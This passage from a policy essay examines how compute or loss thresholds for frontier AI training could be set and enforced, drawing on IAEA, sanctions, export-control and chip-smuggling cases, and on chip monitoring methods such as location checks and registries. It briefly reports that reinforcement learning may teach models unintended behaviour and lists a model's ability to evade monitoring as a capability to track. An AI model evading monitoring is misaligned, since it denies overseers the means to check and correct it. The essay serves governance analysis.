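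Perplexity limits have one clear advantage over compute limits, which is that better algorithms don't make them outdated. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity score with a third of the compute, the limit still applies at the same point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who made this argument in a personal capacity. The staff member called perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

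Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the models score 0.8 and 0.65 per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

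Anthropic responded on 4 December through its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the scores on OpenAI's own curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable.

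Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on loss alone would also encourage them to spend more on RL, which he thinks is more likely to teach models behavior their developers did not intend. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty RL tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the problem that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

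Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments worry about, but they are harder to measure, and regulators can learn them only after much of the training is done.

Compute thresholds share some of these weaknesses, though they can include the operations spent on RL. Their main advantage is that regulators know the amount of compute in advance and can check it against the number of chips, whereas they can't work out a model's perplexity from its electricity use. Compute therefore works best as a first filter, followed by tests of the resulting model to determine whether its developer may continue.

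Both company proposals leave open who would set the limits for everyone. Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that companies could adopt individually. The choice of measure affects which company reaches the limit first, so governments have good reason not to leave that choice to the companies. Any treaty should also allow the measure to be replaced without ratification.

### Speed and legitimacy

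A small coalition can revise thresholds fastest if its members agree and their regulators already have the necessary powers. Three governments that control chips and chipmaking equipment could adopt a new threshold within weeks or months. This advantage shrinks as the group grows, and can disappear under a consensus rule. Although the Wassenaar Arrangement is non-binding, since 2022 it has taken longer to add important new controls than the Montreal Protocol's parties would need to take. The Director-General proposed by MIRI could be even faster than a small coalition, but only because two rival powers would first have agreed to delegate the decision.

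A treaty with Montreal-style adjustments has the better claim to legitimacy. The states that must obey a new limit can vote on it, they receive the proposal months in advance, and their legislatures have approved the procedure, though not each number. Neither the American change on drones nor the confidential qubit threshold met that standard. MIRI's draft treaty would not meet it for most members either, because only the United States and China would vote.

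I expect the extra year to be manageable in most cases. A factor of three is a large error, but negotiators can foresee it and set a lower limit. They can't plan for a sudden discovery that cuts the compute needed a hundredfold. For that, a treaty would need an emergency power like the one in MIRI's draft, with an expiry date so that a temporary limit didn't become permanent without a vote.

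## Who punishes violations

A threshold restrains a government or company only if the penalty for crossing it is likely to outweigh the benefit. A treaty commission and a coalition both depend on national governments to impose that penalty, but they differ in who has to agree before governments act.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a violator gains G if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does, and the probability of getting caught is p. Breaking the rule is a bad bet if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

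pL > (1 − p)G

| Chance of getting caught | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 19 times the gain |
| 20% | More than 4 times the gain |
| 50% | More than the gain |
| 80% | More than a quarter of the gain |

This assumes that a violator who is caught also loses the gain, for instance because inspectors stop the training run halfway. If the violator could keep the finished model, the penalty would have to be larger by G.

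Detection deters violations only if punishment follows. If inspectors find half of all violations but governments punish only 40% of those, a violator's chance of being punished is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. To deter violations, the penalty then has to exceed four times the gain. If governments punished every violation that inspectors found, the penalty would only have to exceed the gain. A veto or a reluctant ally can therefore weaken deterrence as much as poor inspections do.

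### From the inspectors to the Security Council

At the IAEA, inspectors report a suspected violation to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds a breach, the Statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, as *Diversion and non-compliance* (2022) explains. The agency's own penalties are mild, and it can withdraw technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, which requires nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

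The IAEA had dealt with six cases of non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed past violations themselves, and Iraq was already under UN sanctions for invading Kuwait. The cases of North Korea, Iran and Syria, and Iran's second case, are better tests of whether a finding leads to punishment.

| State | Board reports it to the Council | First UN nuclear sanctions after the report |
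|---|---|---|
| North Korea | February 2003 | October 2006 |
| Iran | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | None |
| Iran | September 2026 | None so far, though older sanctions had returned in 2025 |

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the IAEA Board referred it to the UN Security Council a month later. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until October 2006, within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test. By then North Korea already had a nuclear weapon, and it has tested five more since.

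Even after the UN Security Council passes sanctions, its members can withdraw their support. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked violations of the North Korea sanctions. The G7 countries, Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea then set up their own monitoring team without a treaty.

The IAEA Board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board needed a second resolution to report the breach to the UN Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In June 2026 it was still only demanding access (Associated Press, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*). It referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding.

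The IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's mission complained that the Board had acted without consensus, but the IAEA's rules required only a majority. The Security Council discussed the case on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

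The IAEA's experience suggests that a treaty body can find a state in violation over the objections of that state and its allies, as long as it votes by majority. Penalties are harder to secure because a different body, the UN Security Council, decides on them, and its permanent members can veto them. A compute commission could avoid this by ordering penalties itself, but the permanent members would probably ask for vetoes there too. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to any penalty, so either could block a penalty against itself.

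### A penalty that nobody could veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United States, the EU and the UN lifted sanctions. The deal combined both kinds of institution. It was a political commitment, but a binding Security Council resolution endorsed it and the IAEA checked Iran's compliance.

Under the resolution's snapback mechanism, any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its promises. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that would keep the sanctions suspended. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. Continued relief needed the Council's approval, so a veto could only bring the sanctions back.

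France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025, seven years after the United States had left the deal. The vote to continue the relief failed, and UN sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before the mechanism expired. Russia and China could not stop this, but they have since refused to recognise it. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries again rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions, blocking its work. The American envoy said Washington would turn to its partners to strengthen the sanctions, so in practice a coalition enforces them.

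Neither the sanctions nor the bombing has restored inspections. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is.

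*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. The strikes harmed Iran far more than any sanction had (a very large L in the formula), but Iran responded by shutting out the inspectors, which makes a future violation harder to detect (a lower p).

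A compute treaty could borrow the reversed vote. Each member's right to import advanced chips could expire every year unless a majority of the commission renewed it after a satisfactory inspection. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* similarly proposes that the Security Council agree in advance that any state found in breach must temporarily suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive work. Governments may accept a general rule more readily before they know which state it will affect.

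Withholding chips also punishes a violator before it can finish the next violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to deducting tax from wages, and fines and seizures to collecting unpaid tax years later. Belfield would apply the same idea to companies, so a developer who refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Both schemes depend on exporters to stop shipments when the rules require it. If Taiwan or the United States ignored an expired import right, as Russia and China ignore the restored sanctions, the commission would have nothing else to withhold.

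### CoCom and the propeller machines

CoCom had no penalties of its own, so each member government prosecuted its own exporters. The members agreed unanimously on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. By the late 1970s the United States, usually the strictest member in public, was asking for more exceptions than anyone else.

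The best-known violation of CoCom's rules began in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. The firms told their governments the equipment was a simpler type that needed no special approval. CoCom learned of the deal only in late 1985, when an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it.

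Toshiba Machine's contract was worth about $17 million. A Japanese court fined the company two million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two executives suspended sentences. Penalties that small would not deter anyone even if detection were nearly certain.

The United States imposed the heavier punishment. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary from selling to the United States for three years, and excluded their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Toshiba's chairman and president had already resigned. Japan lengthened its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. The coalition got results only after a whistleblower had exposed the sale and the strongest member had decided to punish the companies by restricting access to its own market.

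### Export controls on Russia

The largest recent test of a coalition began in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Within days or weeks, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others restricted exports of chips and other technology to Russia. Nearly forty governments eventually took part. Russia could not veto the controls because it had no vote in any institution that decided on them.

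The effects were smaller than the coalition had hoped. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in early 2024 that Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion. Imports of a broader group of critical components had fallen by nearly 30%. Most of the goods arrived through countries outside the coalition, mainly China and Hong Kong but also Turkey and the UAE. Many carried the brands of companies based in coalition countries.

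Russia also had to pay more. Research at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by nearly 90% between 2021 and 2024, while prices for other buyers rose by about a tenth. If chip controls had the same effect, a developer with a fixed budget could buy only a little more than half as many chips. That would delay a large training run, but a government determined to finish one could pay the extra cost.

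The coalition did better when it threatened the intermediaries. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the UAE began to delay or refuse such payments, and shipments of the most sensitive goods from China and Turkey fell in the following months. The banks had broken no law of their own countries, but they complied because they needed access to the dollar.

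### How a blacklist punishes outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force made that kind of pressure routine. The G7 created this anti-money-laundering body at its 1989 summit in Paris. It now has about forty members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. Experts from other countries examine each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work. Members then decide by consensus which jurisdictions to put on two public lists.

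The grey list contains jurisdictions that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The task force asks governments to apply extra checks to jurisdictions on the blacklist and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

When the Financial Action Task Force lists a country, banks do much of the punishing without further orders, because customers from that country mean more paperwork and legal risk. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often pass the laws the task force wants, although passing them does not guarantee enforcement.

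A similar blacklist for compute would be harder to enforce. Chips are scarce and profitable, so suppliers would have more reason to evade the list than banks have to keep risky customers. Without data as good as the banks', a coalition could also easily list the wrong countries or spare friendly ones.

### American law on foreign-made chips

Few coalitions have a tool that can match the US foreign direct product rule. Export laws normally cover goods that leave a country's own territory, but this rule extends US law to certain goods made abroad. It applies if the goods are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip plant uses American machines and design software, so TSMC may need a licence from Washington to ship a chip from Taiwan to China, even if the chip never passes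 through the United States.

The US government first used the rule on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. The US government added versions of the rule for Russia and for AI chips in 2022.

The United States can also use the rule to reward cooperation. The version aimed at Russia exempted countries that adopted similar controls, and a 2024 version for chipmaking equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others. A government could therefore either enforce its own rules or have the United States enforce American ones against its companies.

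Fines under the rule can still be too low to deter violations. Seagate, which makes hard drives, shipped about $1.1 billion worth of them to Huawei without a licence and paid a $300 million fine in 2023. The Commerce Department said this was more than twice its estimate of the company's profit on the sales. A fine of little more than twice the profit deters a company only if the chance of getting caught is close to one half or higher. Losing American suppliers altogether is a much more frightening threat, at least for a company that cannot replace them.

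Other countries can copy the method. In June 2026 China put ten American entities, including drone makers and rare earth processors, on its export-control list. It also prohibited third parties anywhere from passing Chinese-origin dual-use goods to them, according to MLex's *China hits 10 US entities with export ban over national security concerns* (2026). A company in Korea or Germany that depended on both the United States and China could be punished by one government for obeying the other's list.

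### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of these were comparable to the H100, a single developer who owned all of them could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

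Prosecutors have caught only part of the chip smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 4% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. If 4% were the real chance of getting caught, the loss from being caught would have to exceed 24 times the gain from succeeding to deter smugglers. Other prosecutions make the true figure higher, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the total.

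Many smugglers also risk less than the penalties set out in law. Suppose a dealer in a country that will not extradite him expects to resell a shipment of chips for 50% more than he paid. If officials seize it, he loses what he paid, which is twice his expected profit. The threat of seizure deters him only if the chance of it is above one in three.

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Tom Cotton treated it as another case of diversion to China through shell companies and subsidiaries (Cotton, 2025). US authorities have not established this. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments jointly confirmed a criminal investigation and promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" (AFP, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026).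 The Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

The departments say Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore with local police that month, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the inquiry.

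Trade records raise doubts about how well the cut-off worked. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia says its ban has never lapsed and that Commerce has since let it send only parts and replacements. In 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

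Each GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the month's imports equalled about 44,000 H100s. Importing the chips into Malaysia does not prove that anyone sent them on to China. A Chinese company could instead have rented them there, which US rules did not clearly prevent until November 2026. To find out which happened, a regulator would need records of who used the chips, which customs papers don't contain.

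The joint inspection shows that a coalition can get investigators into a foreign company without a treaty, if the host government agrees. Singapore has also used its own criminal law. In July 2026 its authorities filed new fraud and money laundering charges in a probe into false claims about who would end up using servers from Asus, Dell and Super Micro Computer, according to RANE's *Singapore enforcement action highlights AI chip transshipment risk* (2026). The servers may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. These charges are also unproven.

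The larger weakness is that governments can bargain punishment away. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. An anonymous source in a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that Washington had also refrained from blacklisting dozens of Chinese companies it had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities. The evidence for this second claim is thin, but the suspension alone would lower a smuggler's estimate of the risk. A treaty could make such bargains harder by obliging members to act when the commission finds a violation, provided that the commission was free to do so.

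### Punishing members and friends

Coalitions have a better record than treaty bodies against states outside the agreement. A treaty commission has no authority over a state that never joined unless the Security Council grants it. Member states could still refuse to sell that state chips.

Punishing a member is more awkward, because the other members need its cooperation. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by extending American export rules to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of US companies. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted their firms to honour their contracts, and the French government ordered one company to deliver. The United States penalised several European firms but lifted the measures in November, because the allies had too much at stake to back down and were too important to lose.

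The Financial Action Task Force has done better, perhaps because its reviews are regular and every member faces them. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. It kept Turkey, also a member, on its grey list from 2021 to 2024. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never reached the consensus needed to blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

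The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has been more lenient with the United States. In 2016 its evaluators gave the country the lowest possible rating for its ability to find out who really owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list or the blacklist. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in 2025. CoCom never punished the United States either. The IAEA has had no occasion to punish it, because the NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept full safeguards.

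The best example of a penalty working against the strongest member comes from trade law. In 2003 the World Trade Organization, a treaty body, ruled that American tariffs on steel were illegal. The EU had prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion worth of American goods, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within a month. The ruling gave the EU a legal right to retaliate, and its large market made the threat credible. Later US governments have blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

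## Who collects and holds the monitoring data

Governments can punish a violation only if somebody detects it, and they will act together only if they all trust the evidence. Detection and trust both depend on the monitoring data and on who holds it.

Ansari sorts twenty hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some work today, some are near-term and need engineering but no new science, and some need research and development because nobody has a working prototype. The methods that work today mostly suit a government supervising its own companies, while a treaty would depend more on the unfinished ones.

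| Source of data | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | First buyers and declared shipments | Resale and false papers | Usable now; a full chip registry is near-term |
| Location checks | How far a chip can be from a trusted server | Who is using the chip | Near-term |
| Data-centre declarations | Chips, customers, running time and power | Undeclared sites and runs split between companies | Usable now where owners cooperate |
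| On-chip metering | Number of operations | Older chips, and the purpose of the work | Requires research and development |
| Inspections | Whether declared hardware is in place | Hidden sites and whatever happens between visits | Usable now |

### Sales records and registries

Chip makers know who first bought their chips, and customs agencies know where exporters said they were sending them. A registry would also give each chip an identity and record every owner from factory to scrapyard. Setting one up would be feasible because so few plants make advanced chips, fewer than two dozen in 2023 according to Ansari. Smugglers can swap labels, so engineers have suggested identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy, though that method needs more security testing.

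With a registry, inspectors could do the same sum that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium:

missing chips = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − chips counted today

Suppose a data centre started the year with 20,000 chips, received 5,000 and shipped 1,000 to another site. It should now have 24,000. If inspectors count 23,600, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 400.

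The sum is accurate only if the records behind it are, and those records can be badly wrong. Smugglers have used false shipping papers, and Nvidia reportedly miscounted in the Megaspeed case.

### How a location check works

A location check is possible because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built in at the factory, and the server times the reply. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

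Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than half that distance away:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

For a server in Singapore, this rules out the Chinese mainland. Even Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km away. A cheat could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre because radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km a second. A cautious inspector would therefore assume a radius of 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan. The same reply to a server in Taipei would prove much less, because a large part of eastern China lies within 1,000 km.

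A late reply proves very little, because cables take detours and routers add delay. A chip 300 km away could easily miss the limit. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of each. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

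The check locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could run a copy near the server while the chip worked elsewhere. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting it remotely would go unnoticed. A smuggled chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply, although the missing reply would be a good reason to send an inspector.

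Cost is not much of an obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

### What data centres can declare

A regulator could collect cloud companies' billing records, which cover chip-hours, network traffic and power use, and require similar declarations from companies that run their own data centres. Honest declarations are enough to estimate the size of a training run.

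A developer can exploit the fact that each compute provider sees only its own customers. Ansari describes a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Each provider would have seen one unremarkable job, and only someone able to compare all their records would have had a chance of noticing the full run. Likewise, if ten national agencies don't share their data, a developer can stay below the threshold in each country.

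Splitting a training run across sites is also becoming easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

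Power meters and infrared images can help inspectors find undeclared sites, but they work best for very large clusters. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which a small factory could also draw. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead inspectors to mistake other computing for AI training.

### Counting operations on the chip

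A secure meter on each chip would solve much of this problem, because it would count operations wherever the chip was and whoever owned it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software could interfere with them.

One proposal is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would have up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another is to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case, where it would check everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. The sealed case is easier to protect, though nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

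According to estimates that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work began now, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Anyone who wants a compute limit before then has to rely on other evidence.

A perfect seal is probably impossible, since a government with a specialised laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits. However, it can't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore suggests ensuring that tampering leaves traces, as the IAEA does with its seals. The greater danger is that a government could introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced.

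### Inspections

Inspectors can visit data centres with existing technology, provided the host government lets them in. They don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips in the registry are missing from a site, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of chips inspectors need to sample hardly changes with the size of the site, so a large data centre isn't much harder to inspect than a small one. The owner must not know beforehand which chips the inspectors will pick.

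Counting hardware doesn't reveal what it computed. Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save snapshots of a model during training and store a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Efficient protocols for this do not exist yet.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

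The United States is closer than any treaty body to collecting such data. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced chips sold abroad. A July 2025 committee draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the department one year to require location verification before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

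On 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, the department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring would be much weaker than location tracking if it relied on what the owner reported.

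The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

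On 30 November, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that neoclouds, cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the Commerce Department uses the software's records in its audits.

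The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would make up about 1.5% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's estimate. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to companies that refuse. The software relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, so older chips would need another method.

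Location data also can't enforce the newest American rule. Since 19 November, foreign data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, which equals about 760 H100s if these are the same points as in the chip controls. Enforcing the rule takes customer records, and Nvidia reportedly now demands those too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

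### Beijing's suspicion of backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors and said that no secret backdoor could be good, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Within days, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that the government was discussing software or chip changes to improve location tracking. He did not admit to a backdoor, but his statement probably did little to reassure Beijing.

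A location check with a published design differs from a secret backdoor because the buyer knows it exists and can study how it works. But a Chinese buyer would still have to trust that the American company had built only what it published. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before they could connect. To a Chinese ministry, needing a foreign licence to run its computers would look much like the remote control it feared.

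Independent experts could examine the security hardware if its design were open, so the engineers behind the guarantee processor recommend open-source components. Someone would still have to check that the factory followed the design.

### Four possible holders

At present the chip maker collects most of the data, and the exporting state audits it. A coalition secretariat or a treaty body could take over either or both jobs. The choice affects who learns secrets, who could tamper with the data, and who would believe it.

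| Holder | Who sees the secrets | Who could alter the record | Would an accused state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Company staff, and governments that can compel them | The company | Unlikely, since the company has sales to protect and a home government to obey |
| Exporting state | Its regulators, and possibly its intelligence agencies | The state, or the company that supplied the data | A close ally might; a rival would not |
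| Coalition secretariat | Officials from several members | The host state or the staff, though members' own copies could expose it | Members often would; outsiders rarely |
| Treaty body | International staff, and member governments that receive reports | The staff, though the accused state would have its own copy | More likely, if it had joined and could contest the findings |

The chip maker has the best technical knowledge, but relying on it to monitor compute has drawbacks. Nvidia's customer lists would show which start-ups are growing and which are planning a large training run. Its data would also leave out the chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design. If Nvidia reported a diversion, it might be admitting that it had sold chips to the wrong customer.

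An exporting state can punish false reports, which makes its data more reliable. It would also learn a great deal about its allies' computing. A French military laboratory running American chips, for example, might not want the Commerce Department to know how many it has or how heavily it uses them. European privacy law could also restrict transfers of customer data to the United States, as Ansari notes.

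In a coalition, members could agree to share only totals, or only records of suspicious buyers. This would protect secrets but make it harder to spot a training run split between countries. A treaty body could hold fuller records under immunity from national courts. Gomes favours a multilateral institution of this kind, with a role in hardware checks like the IAEA's in nuclear inspections. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that governments would trust such a body with military data.

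### What the IAEA can see

INFCIRC/153, from 1971, is the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons. It requires each state to keep accounts of all its nuclear material in peaceful use and report them to the agency, which checks them through measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. The aim is to discover in time if a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, has gone missing.

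This system is good at checking what a state has declared, but Iraq showed that it can miss what a state hides. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly verified the declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

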